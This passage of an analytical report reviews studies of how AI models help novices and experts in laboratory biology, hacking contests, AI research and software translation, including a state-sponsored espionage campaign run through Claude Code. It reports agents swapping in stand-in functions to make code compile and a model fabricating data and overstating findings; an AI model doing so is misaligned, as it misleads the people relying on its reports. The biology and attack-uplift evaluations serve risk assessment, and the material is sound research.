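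The trial gives less direct evidence on whether novices notice bad advice. Participants who requested the wrong materials presumably either did not realise the advice was wrong or realised it and found nothing better. These two cases call for different remedies, as the earlier example of the perfect alarm showed, but they look the same in a record of requests. The trial also did not include experts using the same models, so it cannot show how many errors a knowledgeable partner would have caught. Hong and colleagues offer the difference in expertise as a hypothesis, citing other work in which trained researchers got good results from AI. However, those researchers were doing different tasks with different systems.

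The technical participants in the hacking trial come close to being the missing comparison. If novices had failed on the harder chains mainly because they missed errors that a trained person would catch, technical participants with AI should have completed many more of those chains, but almost none did. This suggests that failing to notice errors was not the main barrier on those chains, though the technical participants may not have had enough skill to spot the errors either. In RAND's later re-test, agents running on models from 2026 solved the same exercises in under an hour each, so a better system could do the tasks. But because agents also run their own commands, the re-test does not show whether the older models gave wrong advice or the participants carried it out badly.

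### How much a null result can rule out

The third explanation certainly applies to the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues assumed before the trial that 18.8 per cent of people without AI models and 40.4 per cent of people with them would complete the core sequence. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. So few people finished in either group that the trial lost much of its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

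Given the success rate of the group without models, the researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would raise completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 17 per cent. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the doubling would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this trial had.

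J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of social programmes, warns against reading the null result of an underpowered study as evidence that a programme does not work (*Lessons for assessing power and feasibility from studies of health care delivery*). The same warning applies here, with higher stakes. Researchers usually set statistical thresholds to avoid claiming a gain that does not exist, but when they are testing for danger they have more reason to avoid missing a real gain, which is easy to do in a small trial.

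The trial excludes the predicted gains when they are measured in percentage points, but not when they are measured as ratios. The difference in completion was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −9.9 to 6.9. The gains that the designers and the forecasters had predicted, about 22 and 15 points, lie far outside that interval. The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted ratios of 2.1 and 2.25. The results differ between the two measures because the task turned out to be much harder than anyone had assumed.

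Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if the effect is measured in percentage points. Someone worried about how many people in a large population could succeed may care more about the ratio of success rates, since doubling even a small rate doubles that number. A stricter procedure would set the largest acceptable gain in advance and claim safety only if the whole interval lay below it. If the limit had been a doubling of the success rate, this trial would not have passed, because both the main comparison and the pooled estimate are compatible with a ratio of 2.6.

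Small groups are also unlikely to reveal rare successes. If a model enabled one novice in 200 to finish a task they could not otherwise have done, a group of 77 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one such person, and one extra success would not change the trial's result. An effect that small hardly matters for most purposes, but it could matter for a weapon that one person can use to harm many.

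The population and the task also limit how far the result applies. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. They also allowed only 39 sessions, forbade study at home and barred participants from asking others for help, which made the work harder. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

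### AISI's findings on people without training

Other work suggests larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices on written and computer-based biology tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two findings that are more relevant to laboratory work.

In one AISI study, people without expertise wrote plans for experiments that recover a virus from genetic material. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This odds ratio would mean a success rate of about 20 per cent with models if 5 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, and about 54 per cent if 20 per cent had. AISI counts a plan as feasible if no essential component is missing, and it checked its scoring by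 carrying out selected plans in a laboratory.

That finding is consistent with the laboratory trial, because writing a plan is only part of the work. But the trial's participants failed partly because the models gave them wrong advice, which seems inconsistent with models helping people write feasible plans. The explanation is probably that the laboratory work required more specific advice. A plan can include every essential component in general terms, while DNA assembly requires exact sequences and the right fragments. In separate tests of agents, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the right sequences from online databases but struggled to design a complete ring of DNA, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

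AISI also reports, from its internal studies, that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no comparison group, so the finding does not show that the model improved their chances. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the people without a model learned to grow cells. Success may also lead to heavier use, since people who get further into an experiment have more to ask about. The trial found no link between use and success in growing cells, but its estimate was too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding.

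### Trials and newer models

No published trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with models released in 2026. Such trials take months to run and analyse, and models change in the meantime. Participants in the laboratory study gained access to two new models during its eight weeks, one of them four days before it ended, and the results appeared six months later.

The closest substitute is a comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. In their example, the older model got the choice of DNA fragments and the method for joining them wrong, and the newer one got both right. If wrong advice was what stopped most people at that task, novices with a newer model should do better at it. Some of the gain would come without any improvement in the novices, since they would have fewer errors to correct. The size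 of the gain is uncertain, because participants can still make their own mistakes during the days of laboratory work that follow.

More accurate advice could also make novices less likely to catch the errors that remain. In the 2025 trial, people with models grew more doubtful over the weeks, which gave them a reason to check the answers. A model that is right nineteen times in twenty gives novices much less reason to check, so they may be more likely to miss one of its errors than they were to miss an error from the older models.

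Tests of models working alone can't settle how well novices do with AI help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data. A high score on it would show that a model can read an ambiguous result, but a novice would still have to photograph the right thing, ask about it and act on the answer.

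## People working with AI compared with AI working alone

Neither the laboratory trial nor RAND's hacking trial had a third group in which the model worked alone. Suppose 30 per cent of novices succeed at a task with a search engine and 40 per cent succeed with a model, an uplift of 10 points. If the model alone succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the novices made up for some of its failures, but if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the novices using it did a third worse than the model would have alone. The uplift is 10 points either way, so researchers need a model-only group to tell the two cases apart.

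Comparing the scores of people working with AI to those of AI working alone shows only the net effect of the human partner. Novices who correct ten of the model's wrong answers in every hundred questions, but change ten of its right answers to wrong ones, score the same as novices who copy everything. To tell these two groups apart, researchers need both the model's answer and the person's answer to each question.

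The AI-alone arm also matters for an inability argument. Someone who wants a harmful result can work closely with the model or let it work alone, whichever works better, so the higher of the two scores is the relevant one. A trial that measures only assisted novices can miss it.

### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study led by SecureBio and Scale AI, also tested AI models working alone. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long computer task each, either with models or without. People with models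 could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

Across all the tests, novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16 × more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent, roughly three and a half times the starting rate. The odds ratio's confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, gives an accuracy of about 12 to 27 per cent.

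The gain is large, but on several tests the models did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Work with human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average of the models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model), 0.107 (average) |

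On these tests, the models working alone received each question once, with no follow-up, so a novice could have come close to their scores by pasting in the question and copying the answer. The novices scored 0.253 on the molecular biology test. If they had started from the answers of a model that scored 0.492, they would have had to spoil nearly half of its right answers to score that low, even if they corrected none of its wrong ones. That seems too many to be the whole explanation, and some novices probably consulted a weaker model or described the problem badly. The comparison is also a little unfair to them, because the researchers, unlike the novices, could pick the best model after seeing the scores. Changing a single choice in a model's answer could also lose the mark, because an answer counted only if it included every correct statement on a list and no incorrect ones.

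Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, and the researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is most useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin, because novices scored only about one right answer higher than the models. The study used 18 of the exam's questions, so a score of 0.278 equals five right answers and 0.211 equals slightly fewer than four. The researchers also stopped collecting data on that test early because some participants discovered that the questions were available online in full.

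On the longest task, a virology problem, novices with models did no better than novices without them, scoring 0.534 and 0.582 respectively. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so the models had less to add. The assisted novices beat the average model working alone, but two of the four models refused most or all of the questions and scored zero for each refusal, so their scores are little evidence of what they could have done. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions, and they marked people on seven criteria and models on ten.

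Novices assisted by AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the assisted novices scored 0.277, compared with 0.222 for the experts and 0.051 for the unassisted novices. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Because no experts worked with AI, the study cannot show whether an expert partner would have improved or worsened the models' results.

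### Checking, deference and confidence

About 83 per cent of the participants with models tried at some point to verify a model's output, and about 81 per cent asked for a direct answer to a key question. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other about a step in an experiment and looked elsewhere to settle it. Comparing two models this way takes no expertise, but a contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared models.

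The researchers describe the participants as highly deferential to the models. They report that those who deferred more did better, and suspect that novices scored below the models partly because they relied on them too little. This is plausible, because if a model is right much more often than a person, overriding it is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. But the pattern could also arise because people defer more on easy questions, where the model is usually right. The researchers relied largely on language models to classify behaviour from the participants' written notes, which is weaker evidence than a record of which answers people changed.

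Both groups were overconfident. Novices who reported 100 per cent confidence were right about 45 per cent of the time with models and about 35 per cent of the time without them. So for a given level of confidence, a novice with a model was more likely to be right, but people with models also reported very high confidence much more often. More than half of the answers given with 100 per cent confidence were wrong. In the notice-and-repair model, the chance of noticing those errors is close to zero, because a person who feels certain has little reason to look again.

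### Agents on the scoreboard of a hacking contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. The researchers recruited 41 of the 95 contestants and gave them a chat assistant with a choice of models. Alongside the contest, they tested twelve agent set-ups on the same challenges, combining four scaffolds with three Claude models that the contestants could also use.

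The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than 100 dollars. The worst scored 300. Set-ups running on Sonnet 4.5 solved 49 per cent of the challenges on average, while those on the older and smaller Haiku 3.5 solved 15 per cent. People would therefore seem to add a great deal when compared with one of the weaker agents working alone, but little when compared with the strongest.

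The agents had some advantages, since each could make up to three attempts at a challenge, the developers of the best agent ran it themselves, and the researchers reported another agent's result with the best of six versions of its instructions. Still, one agent nearly won against teams that included people with chat access to the same models. Earlier agents had done less well. According to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, the best AI team in an April 2025 contest finished just outside the top 20 of 403 human teams.

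Tang and colleagues conclude that the contestants' prompts and the context they supplied often held them back more than the models' reasoning did. Contestants with more experience of AI succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for those with little experience. The inexperienced also ran into more errors and accounted for 91 per cent of the refusals. In one case, the assistant refused a request for a target's social security number. But the researchers measured experience by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which partly reflects skill at such challenges, so better prompts can't explain the whole 35-point gap.

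Before the contest, most contestants said they would want to understand a command before running it. But the typical contestant ran it at once and pasted the result back within 23 seconds, and contestants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the conversations and thought these contestants were merely acting as a link between the model and the computer. An agent that runs its own commands does not need that link, so here the person slowed the model's work more than they spoiled it.

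Some novices repeatedly handed over an entire challenge, hoping for a better answer. The paper reports a 13 per cent success rate for this habit, against 27 per cent for novices overall, but an appendix defines the 13 per cent figure as the share of attempts that failed, so it isn't clear that the habit did any harm. Others did well by asking questions. One contestant with no experience in any of the subjects asked the assistant to explain concepts, used the explanations to set its next task, and came second among the equally inexperienced players. That contestant's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

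Contestants who knew the field better told the assistant what they suspected and picked out the relevant error messages and results. Agents can collect error messages themselves, so a better scaffold replaces some of what these people contributed, but it does not supply a good hypothesis about where the weakness lies.

### What a skilled person added to the best agent

Agents and people found different challenges hard. Four of the twelve set-ups solved all three cryptography challenges, most of which mainly required writing and running a program. None solved all three reverse-engineering challenges, in which contestants must work out how a compiled program behaves without its source code. Human teams did better than the agents on these. Most of the agents' failures occurred because the agent kept returning to the same wrong approach or because the scaffold lacked something the challenge required,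 such as a tool that could hold a continuous exchange with a website.

The developers of the best agent then retried the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place. One of the two required the agent to find the password for a program that opened a window on the screen. The agent's computer had no display, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. A person with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times.

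| What held the agent back | What the person did | Could a novice have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| It kept trying to run a program that needed a display | Told it to study the program's code instead | Could notice the repetition, but probably not suggest the alternative |
| A firewall blocked a file it needed | Supplied the file | Yes, once the agent had named the file |
| It had read too little of the code | Confirmed one part of its analysis and told it to look more widely | Unlikely |

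The missing display and the blocked file were faults in the agent's environment, so the fixes are weak evidence about what the model understood. The other interventions required judgement, but each was only a short hint, and the agent did the rest of the analysis itself.

The developers knew in advance which challenges the agent had failed, and they don't appear to have let it try again alone for the same length of time, so it might have solved one of the two without help. The other three challenges remained unsolved even with skilled help.

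### RAND's second test

Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains in Aguirre and colleagues' randomised trial, with or without AI. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that AI agents had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than 20 dollars. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

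A stalled process is an execution failure that a novice could fix, because noticing that nothing is happening and stopping or restarting a program takes no knowledge of security. This help may be small and still decide the result, because an agent that waits for a dead process can use up all its time. A scaffold that stopped silent processes automatically might remove the need for a person.

Both the model and the format changed between the trial and the re-test, so the results don't show that the earlier participants held their models back. People in the trial had up to eight hours but only 2025 chatbots, while the re-test used newer models that ran their own commands. Separating the effects of the two changes would require running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges and giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

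The university contest is a partial substitute, because people and agents there had the same models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, scored 4,300 points in the best scaffold, which would have placed fifth among the human teams. That suggests the format can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. But the challenges were different, so this result does not show that Opus 4.1 could have completed RAND's harder chains.

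Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, so at least one result overstates the ability of the agent that achieved it. As in most such exercises, nobody was defending the targets, and the researchers expect that useful tests will soon need active defenders. A person's judgement about when to hold back might matter more against a defender than it did here, but the re-test provides no evidence on that.

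### Whom AI helped most in Hack The Box's contest

A much larger contest in November 2025 provides weaker evidence. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human teams, over 72 hours and 36 challenges. The company sells security training and uses the results to recommend more of it. Teams were not assigned at random, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. People also supervised the agents, so there was no AI-only group to show whether the supervision helped.

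Press accounts disagreed about who gained from using AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, wrote that experienced teams gained and weaker ones suffered. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. Both can be right, because the contest measured both how many challenges a team solved and how fast it solved them, which Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* lists separately.

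| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage over human teams in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the ranking, while their advantage in speed grew. Strong human teams could already solve most of what the AI teams solved, so they stood to gain more in speed than in challenges solved. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

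Sources still disagree about whether AI teams were faster overall. Hack The Box's report has them 43 per cent faster, but Help Net Security wrote that they were marginally slower on average across all the teams that solved challenges. The report uses median times, so a few very slow teams could explain the difference by raising the average, though this is only a guess. Hack The Box's press release puts lower-performing AI teams at 12.5 per cent slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. That is compatible with AI teams being faster overall, but the effect of AI on the speed of weaker teams is uncertain.

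The 3.2 ratio also needs careful reading. It is the AI teams' solve rate divided by the human teams' on each challenge, averaged across challenges, which gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. If 6 per cent of AI teams and 1 per cent of human teams solved one challenge, and 44 and 40 per cent solved another, the average ratio would be about 3.6, although the AI teams' overall solve rate would be only about 1.2 times the human teams'. In the contest itself, the overall solve rates were 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

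The ratio is also capped, because an AI team cannot solve twice as many challenges as a human team that solves 60 per cent of them. Some of the narrowing at the top would therefore occur even if AI helped everyone equally. Low-ranked teams are not necessarily novices, since the ranking reflects how well teams did, not how much they knew beforehand. The top 5 per cent of AI teams also includes only six teams.

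Hack The Box reports in a later brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 business contest had accounts for AI agents, but cautions that this does not prove the agents caused the better results.

### When a partner adds, subtracts or makes no difference

One more term brings a partner's interference into the notice-and-repair model. Let *c* be the model's success rate when it works alone, and let *s* be the chance that the partner spoils a run that would have succeeded, for example by overruling a right answer. With *n* and *r* as before, the joint success rate is

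*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*) × *n* × *r*.

The partner adds something only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled runs, which happens when

*c* < *nr* / (*nr* + *s*).

As an invented example, suppose a novice fixes 10 per cent of a model's failures and spoils 20 per cent of its successes, while an expert fixes 60 per cent and spoils 5 per cent. The novice improves the results only if the model alone succeeds less than a third of the time, and worsens them if it succeeds more often. The expert improves them as long as the model alone succeeds less than about 92 per cent of the time.

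| Model alone | With the novice | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 67% |
| 60% | 52% | 81% |
| 95% | 77% | 93% |

The novice in the table stays the same, but shifts from helping slightly to hindering seriously as the model improves, because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. A trial of novices with an older model could therefore be wrong about whether they would help or hinder its successor, as well as by how much.

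Spoiling is also easier to fix than a lack of skill. A novice who learns that the model is usually right can stop interfering, which brings *s* close to zero, and the pair then does at least as well as the model alone. Teaching the same novice to repair a flawed plan takes longer. An inability argument should therefore not depend on novices continuing to interfere, and if the model scores well alone, poor results from assisted novices are weak evidence of safety.

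Whether a human partner makes the results worse depends largely on whether the task shows when an answer is right. In a capture-the-flag exercise, people know when they have a correct flag and keep it, so a partner does damage mainly by wasting time or pointing the agent in the wrong direction. The biology questions gave no such confirmation, so a confident novice could replace a right answer with a wrong one without finding out. Partners are therefore most likely to make results worse when the model knows more than they do and the task gives no feedback.

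Human partners help most when they can see that the agent is in trouble and have something it lacks. This may be expertise, such as knowing when to stop running a program and read its code, or access, such as to a computer with a screen or a file on the other side of a firewall. A novice can have that access as easily as an expert.

A partner makes no difference when the agent would have succeeded anyway, or when both lack the same thing the task requires. These cases have opposite implications for safety, because in the first the model can already do the task alone, and in the second it can't do it even with this partner's help. The three challenges that the best agent and its developers could not solve together belong to the second case, but only for those people, that agent and the time they spent.

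## What people step in to correct in research, software and real attacks

In the trials and contests, researchers set the tasks and decided beforehand what counted as success. People who use agents in their own work choose the tasks themselves, leave an agent running for hours or days, and step in when they see a reason to. Accounts from AI research, a large software project and an espionage campaign describe where people stepped in. These accounts have no control groups, so they are better evidence of what people chose to correct than of what the agents couldn't have done alone.

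### Research questions with no obvious right answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results. One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the numbers the model learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, but not when the changes in the data are harmless.

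Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with open access to the web, 3,000 dollars to spend on the model and more for computing. The researchers gave it five days, which they later extended to six.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

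People stepped in three times, and only fixing a bug in the scaffold took technical skill. The bug kept crashing the agents' sessions, and the researchers patched it because it was the one technical obstacle the agents could not get past. The patch restarted the session with a short summary, so each crash still erased some of what the agent had learned. The researchers also gave both agents the extra day and asked for clearer papers when the first versions were almost unreadable.

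The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas. The agents made mistakes once those hypotheses ran into problems. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five faults. The last column of the table is an inference, since nobody tried these corrections.

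| Fault | What the agents did | Who might have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | Dropped ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as findings | An expert, by asking for better data |
| Little creativity when a design failed | Answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims | An expert with a better idea |
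| Failure to abandon a bad approach | Made small changes but never started again | An expert; a novice could see the bad reviews but would not know what to try instead |
| Poor use of time and money | Spent less than half the budget for the model | A novice, though more spending might not have helped |
| Forgetting instructions | Exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified both papers | A novice with a checklist |

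The agent working on personas planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some encouraging results from one, ignored the others and stopped after five hours. The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Like the comparison error in the library example, this mistake came at the end of orderly work that ran without an error message.

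The agents received plenty of criticism. Each could send its paper to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the finished document. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. On the alarm paper, it wrote that a failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", essentially Nguyen's objection.

In notice-and-repair terms, the reviewer did much of the noticing, but the agents still failed at the repair. A human partner who could only point out faults would therefore have added little. However, the reviewer listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

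More time did not make the research succeed either. The persona agent used its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether their scaffold had caused the problems. This agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite mistake with money, using up the whole budget in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Advice to spend more would not have helped either agent unless it also covered what to spend the money on.

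These results come from only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, though a blind reviewer would probably also have objected to faults this serious. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited.

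The collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an idea. A human partner might only need to tell a locked-in agent to start again, but an agent without a better idea would need a person to suggest one. An expert who had already worked through the same early hypotheses could have given either kind of help, but the researchers deliberately gave no hints about the research itself.

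### What OpenAI's researchers still do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers much more work in much less detail. In it, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) noted.

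OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes of its researchers' tasks with agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

That figure does not show how often the agents needed help. If people intervened in 55 of 100 successful tasks, the agents completed the other 45 alone. Without help, they might have completed all 100 if the interventions only saved time, or only 45 if every intervention was essential. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any that a person caused to fail. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, where judgement may have mattered most.

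OpenAI does not describe the interventions, which could range from answering a simple question to replacing the whole plan. Other parts of the post suggest that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what the agents write.

Agents have taken over some of the technical help that colleagues used to give one another. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. People may therefore now step in more often over matters of judgement than over technical problems, but this is a guess based on what agents do well. A researcher may also step in after changing their mind about what they want, which doesn't mean the agent failed.

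### One engineer and a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a more detailed record of corrections in a software project. Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and it often leaked memory and crashed because Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 completed the translation in eleven days, in about 50 automated workflows with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. In most workflows, one copy made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections.

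Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old code should look in the new language. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner read over. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. As the work went on, he read the output, and when he found faults, he had Claude change the workflow that produced them instead of fixing the code by hand.

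| What went wrong | What Sumner did | What the correction required |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sharing one set of files interfered with each other's unfinished work | Banned the commands responsible and later divided the agents among four copies of the code | Knowledge of how programmers share and record changes |
| Told to make the code compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying workarounds | Told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification | Reading the code instead of trusting that it compiled |
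| Some tests used up the computer's resources | Put strict limits on what each test could use, though the machine still crashed several times | Skill in running large computer systems |

Sumner himself forgot to raise a limit on how fast the computer could read and write files, so a single slow search could stall all the agents for minutes. An expert partner can therefore slow the work as well as rescue it.

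A novice would probably have accepted the stand-in functions, since the code compiled. But Bun's tests would have exposed many of them later. The tests make more than a million checks and are written in a language that the translation did not affect, so the agents had to make the new program behave like the old one. Good tests can make up for some of the expertise a partner lacks. Sumner still checked for himself that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

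The whole test suite passed before Sumner merged the new code, but the translation from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also carried out a necessary step. Zig always ran that line, but Rust left it out of the version meant for users, so a feature worked during development and broke after release. Sumner, an expert who had read much of the code himself, missed these subtle errors, as did two reviewing agents that had checked every line.

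The research agents had no comparable test of success, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also ignored rules they had earlier acknowledged, whereas Sumner's new rule against workarounds took effect within hours. He used a different model, gave each copy a narrow job and had other copies enforce the rules, while the research agents had to keep track of their instructions for days. A person who divides the work well may therefore prevent some failures that would otherwise need correcting.

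Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. He also wrote the original program, so few partners could have matched his knowledge of it. His estimate that the job would have taken three engineers about a year is a guess. People are also less likely to publish long accounts of failed rewrites. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer outside Anthropic, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest full release. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic ships the rewritten program, but it doesn't show how well the program works.

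### An espionage campaign

Details of real attacks seldom become public. An exception is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

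Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. The operators chose the targets. The agents in Irregular and Wiz's study were worse at choosing targets than at attacking them. After that, the operators mainly decided whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take.

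In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter machine times, people did about 3 to 5 per cent of the work time here. That is well below Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign, which presumably includes choosing targets and starting each operation.

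People had also built the framework that connected Claude to existing security tools, divided the attack into smaller jobs and tracked progress. As with Incalmo's ready-made attack steps, much of the expertise went into software before the agent started. It is unclear how much of that work the estimate covers, but counting only the minutes spent on approvals would understate what the group contributed.

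The steps that needed the operators' approval show where they wanted control, but they are weak evidence of where Claude would have failed. Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected Claude's recommendations or changed its plans. An intelligence service might insist on approving every break-in, however good the agent was, because discovery would be damaging.

The false findings are stronger evidence of a weakness. Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

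The skill needed for such checks depends on the claim. Even a novice would discover that a password is false by trying it, though perhaps after wasting time. Recognising that an impressive document is already public or has no value takes some knowledge of the target. Checking Claude's claims would also not reveal anything it had overlooked.

Anthropic can see only what the group did with Claude, so it cannot measure the time the operators spent planning or working with other tools. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign gives little direct evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The operation used models from 2025, and RAND's later re-test suggests that newer agents can do more without help.

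### Sessions with less skilled users

OpenAI's researchers, Sumner and the espionage group all had relevant skills, so we can't tell from their corrections what a novice would have noticed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) allows a comparison between novices and experts, though mostly for everyday work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on a bookkeeping program.

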